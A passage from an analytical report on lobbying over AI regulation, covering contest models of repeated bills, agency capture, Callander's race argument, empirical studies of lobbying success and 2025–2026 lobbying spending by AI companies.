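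*Enduring Rents* (Aidt and Hillman, 2008) analyzes temporary victories more generally. A "rent" is a benefit, such as a protected market, that a government decision gives to the winner of a lobbying contest. In each period of the model, there is some probability that the winner keeps the rent without a new contest. As that probability rises from zero to one, the amount at stake in each contest rises from one period's benefit to the value of holding the rent forever. Aidt and Hillman find that, if lobbies spend the full value of what is at stake in each contest, the share of the rent's value that they eventually use up does not depend on how secure the rent is, because lobbies spend less on each contest for a less secure rent but compete for it more often.

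In two rows of the table, the lobbies' combined spending comes to 20 after discounting. They spend 20 once when both results are permanent, and 2 every session when both last one session. Low lobbying spending in one year may therefore mean only that the lobbies expect to lobby on the bill again.

AI bills are closer to the case in which only one side's victory is final. *The Social Cost of Rent Seeking When Victories are Potentially Transient* (Stephan and Ursprung, 2008; first published in 1998) analysed contests that end if one side loses but continue if the other does. Stephan and Ursprung found that greater asymmetry does not necessarily reduce total spending, even though such contests can end early. In the example here, it reduces spending from 20 to about 13 after discounting.

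### Discouraged defenders and retaliating winners

*Investment under Uncertainty in Dynamic Conflicts* (Polborn, 2006) models repeated lobbying in which whoever won last time has the advantage of defending the status quo. Advocates who get a law passed would then gain the advantage their opponents had held. In the model, groups challenge the status quo much more readily than in a one-period contest, and changing it costs little compared with the prize. This is another possible answer to Tullock's puzzle about why lobbies spend so little.

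Challengers may still do better to wait for a good moment. In the two-period model in *Dynamic lobbying conflicts* (Polborn and Sahakyan, 2007), the option of attacking later works against a "defender discouragement effect", which often makes change cheaper than in a single contest. The opponents in the repeated-bill example are similarly discouraged, because they have to fight again if they win.

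Discouragement can also hurt the advocates, who have to win at every veto point. Konrad's *Dynamic Contests* (2010) gives an example in which two players compete for a prize of 1, and one needs a single victory while the other needs two. If the player who needs two wins the first round, they are level, and each can expect to gain only a quarter after subtracting the effort spent on the deciding round. That player therefore has a quarter to gain from the first round, while the opponent has three-quarters to lose. The player who needs two victories wins the first round with probability 0.25 and the deciding round with probability 0.5, so the overall chance of winning the prize is one in eight.

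The effect is far stronger when the stakes are unequal. If a bill with stakes of 25 and 100 has to survive two full contests in the same session, say in committee and then on the floor, its chance of becoming law is about 0.005. If the bill can return every year, that rises to only about 0.012 a session, or less than 4 percent within three sessions. The 0.41 figure therefore depends on a single decisive stage. Real bills often get past several stages, probably because opponents do not fight each one at full strength, but persistence is worth much less when opponents can do so.

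Opponents who expect to lose eventually can still benefit from delay. *Pollution Abatement Investment When Firms Lobby Against Environmental Regulation* models a firm that expects a higher pollution tax. If the date of the increase is fixed, the firm can best shrink the increase with one large lobbying investment on that date. It can best postpone the increase by investing continuously, at a rising rate, for a while. Uncertainty about the timing gives the firm more incentive to lobby, and lobbying takes money away from cutting pollution. If frontier-AI developers behave the same way, an uncertain start date for a law would encourage lobbying and might slow their preparations to comply. A postponement after enactment, as in the EU's Digital Omnibus, can be worth as much to a company as blocking the law for the same period.

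A laboratory experiment gives some reason to doubt that people ease off as these models predict. In *Indefinitely repeated contests with incumbency advantage*, Deck, Dorobiala and Jindapon (2025) had 80 volunteers at the University of Alabama, mostly business students, buy raffle tickets for a prize of 1,000 lab dollars. Pairs played repeatedly, with a one-in-six chance of stopping after each contest. In half the sessions, the winner of each contest carried three-fifths of their tickets into the next.

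Theory predicted that each pair would spend a total of 500 without the carryover and about 452 with it. In the early rounds, after the first contest of each round, pairs spent about 694 without the carryover and about 957 with it. By the last two rounds, spending with the carryover rose to about 1,038, more than the prize was worth. The carryover discouraged challengers, while previous winners tended to retaliate. Professional lobbyists answer to clients and have much larger sums at risk than these students did, so they may not overspend in the same way. Still, companies that have just beaten a bill might lobby more when it returns, whereas in the repeated-bill calculation they spend the same amount every time.

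### When the fight moves to an agency

Lobbies can keep fighting a law after it passes if an agency has to write the detailed rules, as with the Volcker Rule. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) models this second round of lobbying. An industry group can offer contributions to Congress while the law is being written, and can lobby the agency after it proposes a rule. Lobbying weakens the rule but costs the industry money. It also burdens the agency, such as by taking up time to answer comments and lawsuits.

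An agency might want a rule of strictness 10, on a scale where 0 means no regulation. Under one set of costs that fits Groll and O'Halloran's formulas, it proposes 16, knowing that the industry will lobby for a weaker rule, and ends up with 8. If lobbying is five times as burdensome for the agency, it proposes 0. The industry then gets everything it wants without lobbying, because the threat of lobbying is enough. Groll and O'Halloran suggest this as a definition of agency capture, and capture of this kind would not appear in lobbying records.

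Congress can anticipate the pressure. In the first case, a Congress that wanted a strictness of 8 would do best to choose an agency that wanted 10. The model has only one interest group, which represents industry, so it leaves out safety organisations that might lobby the agency for stricter rules.

The repeated contest over a bill depends on how much of it survives agency rulemaking. If both sides expect an agency to weaken the rules substantially, passage is worth less to advocates and harms opponents less. The two sides' stakes may shrink by different proportions, so the odds of passage could rise or fall. The assumption that enactment is permanent fits a bill that writes its duties into the statute better than one that leaves them to later rules.

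### Callander's race

The model of a repeated contest also assumes that neither lobby's strength changes. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that the AI industry will grow stronger. Policymakers need to see a technology in use to learn what harm it does, but while they learn, the industry grows and gains political power. By the time they know which rules they want, the industry may be strong enough to block them. Callander calls this a race between policymakers and a new interest group.

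Callander identifies four things that turn an industry's economic size into political power. Numbers are the votes of people who work in the industry or its supply chain, and coverage is how well those votes are spread across electoral districts. Message is how sympathetic the public is to the industry, and money can pay for campaigns. An industry with few employees can still have plenty of money. Callander's example is cryptocurrency, which drew on the huge market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

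Early companies may also use their power against later competitors by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own approach. Newcomers then have a reason to copy that approach, even if another would have been better or safer.

One of Callander's remedies is to give AI regulation to an independent agency, to keep market power from becoming political power. A legislature could create a new agency or choose an existing one early, before companies and activists can seek out the regulator they like best. The Senate's 60-vote hurdle would then help protect the agency if the industry wanted to take away its powers. Callander accepts that the industry could capture the agency. In Groll and O'Halloran's model, even an agency that wants strict rules may give way if fighting the industry is costly enough.

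Callander's other remedy is to shape the industry so that no part of it holds all the ingredients of political power. For instance, rules could separate the businesses with the most money from those with many jobs and a popular message. Regulators would also need to consider whether to regulate the underlying language models or the applications built on them, since this affects how the industry divides. Ideally, rival firms would lobby against each other and reveal useful information in the process.

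Callander's chapter makes a short argument without a formal model or new data. It does not establish how fast AI companies gain influence, and an industry can lose public sympathy as it grows. But adding a simple version of the race to the repeated contest shows how much the race could matter. In this version, each opposing dollar counts once in the first session, twice in the second and four times from the third session onwards, with everything else unchanged.

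| Session | Advocates spend | Opponents spend | Chance of passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 0.16 |

When opponents grow stronger over time, the bill's chance of passing on the first attempt is slightly higher than the 0.41 in the steady contest. The advocates lobby harder because they know this is their best chance, and the opponents do not yet benefit from their growing strength. The chance of passing drops quickly on later attempts. The bill has a 0.66 chance of passing within three sessions, compared with 0.79 in the steady contest, and most of the 0.66 comes from the first attempt.

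### Whether to wait for evidence

Nobody yet knows what the best rules would be, which is a reason to wait despite the argument for moving early. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a technology's dangers over time. They find that the society should adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption.

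*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) is closer to Callander's view of how learning works. If people discover harms only by using AI, slowing adoption also slows their discovery. Callander credits Gans with working out when a government should let the industry grow despite the risks, and when it should speed up growth to learn sooner. Gans compares cases in which society can and cannot reverse adoption. Callander adds that adoption becomes harder to reverse as the industry gains political power, so a government that waits for better information may be unable to act on it.

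Companies may already know more about the dangers than regulators do. In earlier work, Callander and Hongyi Li found that regulators have trouble getting this information from firms that hope to profit, and more trouble when the market is more competitive. That finding is in tension with Callander's hope that competing firms will inform policymakers through their lobbying. The hope may still be reasonable if the firms want different rules, but having more competitors is not enough.

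A restricted trial could give regulators some information before the industry grows. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether to release an AI system immediately or test it in a "sandbox", a controlled setting with limited use. After a test, the regulator would either release the system or withdraw it. In their model, this approach produces the best outcome for society, but a tax equal to the expected harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs.

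The sandbox plan needs a regulator that can still reject a system after the test. Rejecting a system is easier when it has a few thousand trial users than when millions of people and businesses depend on it, so Callander's problem may be less severe with a sandbox than with full release followed by regulation. However, a sandbox would not reveal harms that appear only with widespread use.

These models do not directly show whether a particular frontier-AI bill should pass now. A bill that requires incident reports or outside audits could help a government learn, but one that writes detailed technical standards into law might lock in a mistake. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* makes a related case for preserving governments' ability to respond to very powerful AI later, because technology often advances faster than the law. If Callander is right, doing nothing is a poor way to preserve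 that ability.

### Do returning bills get easier or harder to pass?

In the simplest repeated contest, an unchanged bill has the same chance of passing every session, so its total chance of becoming law rises with each attempt. The chance per attempt would rise if opponents became discouraged or advocates built up useful connections. In Callander's race, that chance falls as the industry grows. A researcher could compare how often similar bills pass on their first, second and third attempts to see which pattern holds.

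Simply comparing success rates across attempts would be misleading because the easiest bills pass first. Suppose half of all bills have a 60 percent chance of passing in every session and the other half have a 20 percent chance. The overall success rate would be 40 percent on the first attempt, 33 percent on the second and 28 percent on the third, even though no individual bill had become harder to pass. If sponsors reintroduce only their most promising bills, or weaken bills before reintroducing them, later attempts will instead look easier.

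Following bills with nearly the same text through several states would give better evidence. If Callander's argument is right, their chances of passing should fall more in states where AI companies have gained the most jobs, money or public support than in states where the industry has hardly grown. If their chances held steady or improved in both groups, that would count against the race. Researchers would also need to account for changes of governor and party control, and for AI accidents that made voters more worried.

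Lobbying totals would be a poor substitute, as they are in the single contest. In the race example, the opponents spend less each session while their chance of winning rises.

Researchers can test separately whether permanence matters. If the repeated-contest model is right, bills that expire after a few years should attract less spending per attempt than permanent ones, and they should pass less often if their supporters and opponents are otherwise similar. State bills should also do worse when both sides expect Congress to preempt them soon, since opponents then need to block them for only one more session.

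There are few cases to test so far. In California, SB 53's success after the veto of SB 1047 could reflect the second attempt, the milder text or both.

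## Statistical studies of lobbying and policy change

Researchers who study lobbying outside AI policy have far more cases to compare, sometimes thousands of bills, so they can check whether the better-funded side usually gets its way.

### How often policy changes

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington through two Congresses. Case studies of lobbying tend to pick famous fights, so the team asked lobbyists to name the federal issue they had dealt with most recently, and gave more active organisations a greater chance of selection. The sample included both trade relations with China and Medicaid payments for social workers' services in nursing facilities. Between 1999 and 2002 the researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They grouped all the advocates who wanted the same result on an issue into a "side".

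| Policy outcome | Issues after the first two-year period | Issues after the second |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy had not changed on 69 percent of the issues after the first period, or on 59 percent after the second. When it did change, the change was more often large than small. Advocates were still active on 87 of the 98 issues after the first period. Farm groups had a bill to open trade with Cuba reintroduced in every Congress from 2001, but it never came close to passing. By this standard, AI bills that stall and come back are not unusual.

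Whether a 41 percent rate of change is low depends on what one expected. A commentary from the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, called 40 percent "an astonishing success rate", given how hard it is to get anything done in Washington. But the figure includes policy changes that would have happened without lobbying.

An unchanged policy can also be the result of earlier lobbying. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of student loans. At the time, private banks made the loans and the federal government guaranteed them, so the banks earned money without taking any risk. The banks had won that arrangement long before and only had to keep it. A study that measures changes from the current policy will miss such victories.

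Among US advocates, 81 percent of those defending the status quo reported at least some success, compared with 41 percent of those seeking change, according to *You (Probably) Don’t Know How Pressure Politics Work*, a Substack essay about AI lobbying by cainhillier. cainhillier credits the figures to the political scientist Christine Mahoney, who interviewed 149 advocates in Washington and Brussels about 47 issues for *Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union* (2007). She also used those interviews in her book *Brussels Versus the Beltway*. The figures probably come from one of these two works.

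The gap is large, but the essay reports only 65 US cases, so a few different answers would noticeably shift either percentage. The percentages also describe advocates, not bills, and several advocates may have shared one victory. Because "some success" includes partial success, a weakened bill can count as a success for both its supporters and its opponents. The numbers fit the status-quo advantage, but they don't mean that 81 percent of AI bills will fail.

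### Whether the richer side wins

Baumgartner and colleagues collected data on each organisation's lobbying spending, campaign contributions, staff, membership and other resources. They then calculated the correlation between these resources and success, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For individual organisations, the correlations ran from −0.04 to 0.08. An index combining ten kinds of resources for a whole side had a correlation of 0.08. In the 2008 manuscript of the book, the side that spent more on lobbying won on 52 percent of the issues where the comparison was possible, and the side that gave more to campaigns won on 47 percent.

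In the published book, the side with more high-level government allies, such as party leaders or the White House, won 78 percent of the time. The figure in the manuscript was 45 percent, based on 31 issues. Comparisons based on so few issues can evidently change a lot when researchers revise the data, though in both versions the side with more campaign money won about half the time.

The cainhillier essay takes the book as clear evidence that spending and success have no meaningful relationship. That is too strong. The book's fuller statistical models compare each side's resources with those of its opponents, and hold constant other factors such as whether the president's administration has taken a position. They give these estimated chances of success in the first two-year period:

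| | Sides seeking change | Sides defending the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly resourced compared with opponents (20th percentile) | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Well resourced compared with opponents (80th percentile) | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Administration not on the other side | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Administration on the other side | 0.06 | 0.29 |

Better resources nearly double a challenger's chance of success. Defenders with better resources fail 6 percent of the time instead of 24 percent. The administration's position matters more than either advantage. After four years, the effect of resources is weaker for defenders and has disappeared for challengers, so money may affect when a policy changes more than whether it does.

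Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance of resources. The status quo survived on six of the seven issues where its defenders had the advantage, and challengers got a change on five of the twelve where they had it. Baumgartner and colleagues take these results as a sign that the wealthier side tends to win when resources are so unequal. The results give little support for this among challengers, whose 42 percent success rate was close to the 40 percent rate of policy change across all issues with organised interests on both sides.

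Even a very small effect can justify a large lobbying budget. Kang's 2016 study of energy lobbying in the US Congress, *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, found that spending changed a policy's chance of enactment very little but still paid the companies well. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule would cost a company $400 million, and that $1 million of lobbying makes it half a percentage point less likely to pass. The lobbying saves the company $2 million on average, twice what it cost. A researcher with 98 issues could not detect a shift that small, and the company's own executives might not know whether they had made a difference. Companies may therefore have good reason to spend heavily on lobbying even when it correlates weakly with outcomes and gives them little control over the result.

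### Which interests prevail

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page compared US policy with the wishes of average citizens, affluent citizens and organised interest groups. They found that average citizens had little or no influence of their own once the other two groups were taken into account. Critics replied that affluent and middle-income Americans agree on most policies. Each group's influence therefore has to be estimated from the smaller set of issues on which they differ.

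This conclusion seems hard to reconcile with Baumgartner and colleagues' weak correlations. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to explain both Gilens's work and theirs by suggesting that a small, entrenched top tier of lobbying groups does influence policy, while the total resources on the two sides of an issue cancel out. Baumgartner and colleagues had tested a similar idea by counting how many members of *Fortune*'s "Power 25", a list of lobbies with the strongest reputations in Washington, were on each side. Having more of them made no difference to success, partly because they were often on opposite sides. The top-tier explanation may still hold for groups that a magazine's survey would overlook.

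Business does better against some opponents than others. In Baumgartner and colleagues' sample, business won nine of the eleven issues on which labour unions opposed it. It won nine and lost seven against coalitions that joined citizen groups with unions or professional associations. On most issues, though, businesses were on both sides, so no single business position could win or lose.

Business often loses lobbying disputes in the European Union. In the manuscript *When and why does business lose*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall studied 1,043 lobbying organisations and other non-state actors on 112 disputed issues in 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. The Commission, the Parliament and citizen groups often wanted a change that business opposed, and final laws tended to move policy towards the citizen groups' position. Business did worse when an issue was more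 contentious and when the Parliament had more power over the law. The published version, *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, acknowledges that two earlier studies, by Klüver and by Mahoney, found that the type of group made no difference.

LSE's *Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups* (2015), the researchers' summary of their study, reports that the data came from interviews with Commission officials. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Flawed methodology and assumptions behind claim business losing Brussels lobby* (2015) objects that these officials were hardly neutral. The campaign group also criticises the study for placing each lobby's position and the outcome on a scale from 0 to 100, since one law may have hundreds of amendments and a lobby can win some and lose others.

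The scale also doesn't measure influence, because it doesn't compare the final law with the one that would have resulted without lobbying. A group can have a great deal of influence and still be less successful than its opponents. Suppose the existing policy is at 0, where business wants it to stay, the Commission and citizen groups want 100, and the final law lands at 60. Business counts as a loser because policy moved away from its position. But if the law would have landed at 90 without business lobbying, the lobbying moved it 30 points toward what business wanted.

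The sample of 70 laws also includes only proposals that the Commission had already made, so it leaves out any idea that companies persuaded officials to drop beforehand. This probably explains part of the contrast with the United States, where Baumgartner and colleagues included ideas that never got far. The EU study is still good evidence that business doesn't always get what it wants once a proposal is public.

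### Finding lobbied bills from their text

Studies based on lobbying records cover only the lobbying that lobbyists disclose. Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020), in *Which bills are lobbied*, tried to detect lobbying from the wording of bills. They trained several computer models to distinguish about 54,000 bills in the US Congress that appeared in lobbying disclosures from about 48,500 that didn't.

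Slobozhan and colleagues assumed that lobbying changes a bill's text, for instance by adding provisions that protect a company from competition. Their best models correctly classified about 78 percent of bills as lobbied or unlobbied, compared with 50 percent for guessing on evenly split groups. Given one lobbied and one unlobbied bill, the models ranked the lobbied one higher about 86 percent of the time. This rose to 95 percent for bills that appeared in lobbying records at least 50 times.

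The study's results don't establish that lobbying changes the wording of bills. The most useful clues included the names of particular legislators and words such as "insurance", "infrastructure" and "abortion". A model can learn that insurance bills attract lobbyists without detecting any phrase a lobbyist wrote. A better test would compare successive drafts of the same bill, before and after lobbyists asked for changes. The study also doesn't cover whether lobbied bills became law.

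The researchers then looked for bills that resembled lobbied ones but were missing from the disclosures. One of the 25 strongest matches was the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a Senate bill that would have made companies check automated decision systems for bias. Slobozhan and colleagues suggest that some such bills may have been lobbied without disclosure, but they also mention delays in the records. Delay is enough to explain this bill's absence, because they collected their lobbying data in January 2019 and senators introduced the bill in April.

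### Why a correlation can mislead

Nearly all of these studies compare what lobbies did with what happened afterwards. But lobbies choose which bills to fight partly by how likely the bills are to pass. Suppose that lobbying against a bill always lowers its chance of passing by 10 percentage points, and that a trade association can choose among 100 bills. Without lobbying, 50 weak bills each have a 20 percent chance of passing and 50 strong bills each have a 60 percent chance. If the association wants easy wins to show its members, it opposes only the weak bills. Those pass 10 percent of the time and the strong ones 60 percent, a 50-point gap that makes lobbying appear five times as powerful as it is. If the association opposes only the strong bills, which are the bigger threat, those pass 50 percent of the time and the weak ones 20 percent. Opposing a bill then appears to help it, as it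 did in the contest model.

The same difficulty affects studies of individual votes. According to the cainhillier essay, lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff explained this in 2006 by describing lobbying as a subsidy, in which a lobby lends its research and drafting skills to a sympathetic office that is short of staff. The legislator's vote will then match the lobbyist's wishes even if the help did not change it, though the help may have changed how much the legislator got done.

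Spending by one side also provokes spending by the other. Suppose that a bill has a 50 percent chance of passing when nobody lobbies, that an unanswered industry campaign cuts this to 20 percent, and that an equal campaign by supporters restores it to 50. If supporters always respond, bills with expensive fights pass as often as bills with none. Spending then has no correlation with passage, even though either side would do much worse if it alone stopped lobbying. Baumgartner and colleagues found signs of this pattern in their sample. Across issues, the resources of the two sides rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.44 where policy stayed the same and 0.40 where it changed.

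Coalitions of rich and poor organisations also make it harder to measure how money affects outcomes, because everyone on a side gets the same result. When telephone companies wanted Congress to abolish a 3 percent tax on phone bills, they paid for the whole campaign and recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations to "put a human face" on it, but the campaign failed. In another case, drug companies and AIDS activists jointly lobbied for more federal money for medicines, with each company contributing $5,000 and each activist group $500. They succeeded, which counts in the data as a win for poor organisations as well as rich ones.

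Influence is hardest to measure when it comes from threats that work without being carried out. In a hypothetical case, a company tells ten committee chairs that it will spend $5 million fighting each bill they let advance. Eight drop their bills. The other two go ahead, the company spends $10 million, and one of the two bills passes. The records show eight failures with no spending and a 50 percent pass rate where the company spent heavily, so lobbying looks useless even though the threat stopped eight bills. In Groll and O'Halloran's model, an agency that expects a costly fight can also give way. Baumgartner and colleagues' sampling could catch some of these cases, but only if a lobbyist was still working on the issue when the interviewer called.

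To avoid these problems, a researcher needs lobbying to change for a reason unrelated to a bill's prospects. For instance, a trade association might lose a large member through a merger and have to cut its budget in the middle of a session. If the bills it was opposing at the time did better than similar bills elsewhere, the difference would be much better evidence of lobbying's effect than a comparison of bills with low and high lobbying spending.

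### What carries over to AI

AI bills are unusual among the issues lobbyists work on. Baumgartner and Leech examined more than 19,000 lobbying reports and found that half of a random sample of 137 issues attracted 15 interest groups or fewer, while eight issues attracted more than 300 each. The busiest 5 percent of issues accounted for over 45 percent of the lobbying. Averages across all issues therefore describe many quiet disputes that the public never hears about, whereas AI regulation is now a public issue.

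Publicity makes complete victories rarer. In Mahoney's US data, as the cainhillier essay reports them, 40 percent of advocates got everything they wanted on issues with no press stories, and none did on issues with 51 or more. A study of the Wisconsin legislature by Grasse and Heidbreder, cited by Slobozhan and colleagues, likewise found that lobbying was associated with bills' outcomes and that public attention weakened its effect. But publicity doesn't seem to prevent change. Four of the seven most prominent issues in Baumgartner and colleagues' sample ended in significant change, although three of the four were major presidential initiatives. On this evidence, a prominent AI bill is more likely to end in a compromise that disappoints everyone than in a complete victory for a company or a safety group.

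Splits within the industry also have precedents. Around 2000, the US Environmental Protection Agency required refiners to cut the sulphur in petrol. Car makers sided with environmental groups, and small refiners led the opposition. Large refiners cared less, and Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that they may even have welcomed the rule because its cost fell harder on small competitors. The rule survived. An AI company that supports a frontier-AI bill could divide its industry in the same way. Advocates of change were also divided on 22 of the 98 issues, where several sides wanted different changes and worked against one another, whereas defenders of the status quo almost always formed a single side. Safety organisations, unions and civil-rights groups risk working against one another when each backs its own AI bill.

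The idea of a status quo is harder to apply to a subject that changes this quickly. The cainhillier essay points out that opponents of regulation defend a light-touch system that the White House supports, which should help them. In Baumgartner and colleagues' data, significant change followed within two years on only one of the eighteen issues where the administration defended the status quo. On preemption, though, the companies are the challengers, and each new state law adds to the status quo they would have to overturn. The effect of leaving the law alone can also change as the technology does. If a legislature passes nothing for four years, the same statutes govern much more capable systems at the end than at the beginning.

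These studies do not estimate lobbying's effect on any frontier-AI bill, since none of their samples runs past 2019. The cainhillier essay applies their findings to AI by analogy and has no new data on bills. A direct test would link lobbying on many AI bills to what happened to those bills. If well-resourced campaigns succeeded 32 percent of the time and poorly resourced ones 17 percent, as Baumgartner and colleagues estimated, a simple comparison would need about 125 bills in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Far fewer frontier-AI bills have reached a decision. A researcher could add state bills on other AI subjects, but legislators copy from one another, so several versions of Colorado's law, for example, would not be independent tests.

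## What spending and bill records show about AI lobbying

Lobbying disclosures, which US law requires every quarter, are probably the first place to look for a link between lobbying and the fate of AI bills. They are good evidence that a company paid people to influence the federal government on some subject, but much weaker evidence of how hard it lobbied on a particular bill or what it wanted.

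### What US lobbying reports contain

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers paid contact with members of Congress, their staff and senior executive-branch officials. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a client's lobbyist as someone who makes more than one such contact and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. Research to prepare for a meeting counts as lobbying. An organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and an outside firm must register if it expects to earn more than $3,500 a quarter from lobbying for a client.

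GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, explains that each quarterly report names the client, the lobbyists, the general issue areas, and the chambers and agencies lobbied. Each report also gives a total for income or expenses, for which the U.S. Code's *Sec. 1604* requires only a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. According to a Public Affairs Council presentation (2026), a company's total includes staff time and overheads, fees to outside firms, and dues to coalitions and trade associations that lobby.

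A company doesn't have to disclose which legislators its lobbyists met, what they asked for, or how much it spent on each issue. A chief executive who visits a few senators a year usually falls below the 20 percent threshold and doesn't have to be named. Most career civil servants are not on the list of covered officials, so a company can talk to many of the people who draft regulations without making a "lobbying contact". The spending totals generally exclude grants to think tanks.

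*Feeling the Elephant*, another essay by Hillier on the cainhillier Substack, gives an example from late 2024. Microsoft paid $60,000 to West Front Strategies, a Washington firm whose report listed AI with cloud computing, supply chains, privacy and government surveillance. All of the $60,000 might have gone to lobbying on AI, or almost none of it. Keyword searches of the filings have similar problems. "Safety" can mean protecting children online or controlling advanced AI, and before mid-2025 nearly all the filings Hillier found on federal preemption were about banks and other financial institutions.

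The amounts lobbyists report seem fairly reliable. From a sample of 101 reports, GAO estimated that lobbyists had documents to support their income or expenses in 94 percent of cases, and only about 2 percent of those were off by $10,000 or more. But the law doesn't require GAO to look for people who should have registered and didn't, or to check whether a report covers all of a lobbyist's work.

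### Registers in the EU and the states

Companies in the EU's Transparency Register report their lobbying costs once a year as a range, not an exact figure, and list the main EU proposals they try to influence. Groups that don't represent commercial interests report their whole budget and main funders instead of their lobbying costs, so the register can't directly compare a company's lobbying budget with a campaign group's.

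In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign for tighter limits on corporate lobbying, added up the digital industry's entries for lobbying spending. The total was €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. It covers lobbying on all EU laws that affect these companies, not just the AI Act.

US states set their own lobbying disclosure rules. California requires companies to report their spending and the bills they lobbied on, but not their positions on those bills. Its legislative committees partly fill this gap by listing registered supporters and opponents in their published bill analyses. Colorado requires lobbyists to disclose whether they support, oppose, monitor or want to amend a bill, which makes its records much more useful for studying who wanted what.

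### The latest federal figures

Companies filed their lobbying reports for July to September 2026 in October. Meta spent the most on lobbying of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Infobae, an Argentine news site, took the figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI from the companies' filings. The second-quarter figures come from *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) and *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

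| Company | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

Much of this money went to lobbying on issues other than frontier-AI bills. In the second quarter, Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy infrastructure, as well as AI transparency. In the third quarter, Nvidia discussed 6G networks and quantum computing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Anthropic lobbied on a bill that would make data-centre developers pay their electricity costs, and OpenAI lobbied on copyright.

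Nvidia's narrow lead over Anthropic may be due to accounting. A company can calculate its total using either the lobbying law's definitions or the tax code's. Infobae reports that Nvidia used the tax code, while Anthropic and OpenAI used the lobbying law. The tax-code method includes state lobbying and grassroots lobbying (efforts to get the public to pressure lawmakers), which the lobbying-law method leaves out, but it counts contacts with fewer executive-branch officials. Some of Nvidia's $2.15 million may therefore have paid for work that Anthropic and OpenAI would not have counted.

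### Why one total is $1.7 million higher

The three filings from Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI add up to $5.79 million. But *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the three companies' combined spending at about $7.5 million.

Infobae attributes the gap to the different accounting methods. Those methods make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain how three reported totals could add up to $7.5 million. More likely, POGO also counted the separate reports that outside lobbying firms file. Companies must already include those firms' fees in their own totals, so adding the two would count the same money twice.

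Other figures fit this inference. POGO reports a 22 percent increase from the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. The companies' own filings for that quarter came to $4.42 million. The gap was therefore about $1.7 million in both quarters, which is consistent with the companies paying outside firms similar amounts in each.

Estimates of Nvidia's spending in 2025 differ in the same way. Infobae gives $6 million, while *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing Bloomberg, gives $4.9 million. The $1.1 million difference is close to what Nvidia seems to have paid outside lobbyists that year, since Bloomberg Government reports that the Recording Industry Association of America paid its lobbyists more than $1 million and describes that amount as rivalling Nvidia's.

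The combined lobbying spending in the companies' own filings rose 31 percent in one quarter, an even faster increase than POGO reported.

### Growth since 2022

OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in all of 2023 and $800,000 in the first half of 2024, according to *AI Lobby Expands*. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million a year later. Meta's spending fell by about $900,000 over the same period, to $7.1 million. Spending has grown fastest at companies that barely lobbied a few years ago, but they still spend much less than Meta.

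More organisations are lobbying on AI as well. Henshall (2024) reported in *TIME* that their number rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in politics, counted more than 550 in the first half of 2024. *Generative Influence*, a report by Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group that campaigns against corporate power, found that more than 3,500 people lobbied on AI in 2025. That is about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, and 168 percent more than three years earlier.

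Public Citizen counted anyone who reported lobbying on AI at least once in the year, so somebody who raised it in one meeting about hospital funding would count the same as a full-time AI lobbyist. Some of the growth may also be relabelling. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts*, lobbyists have turned existing careers in technology policy into AI work, and one of them, Mike Hettinger, said that mentioning AI gets attention in Congress. That gives lobbyists good reason to describe as AI a product they called "analytics software" in 2021.

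### Whether all the money opposes regulation

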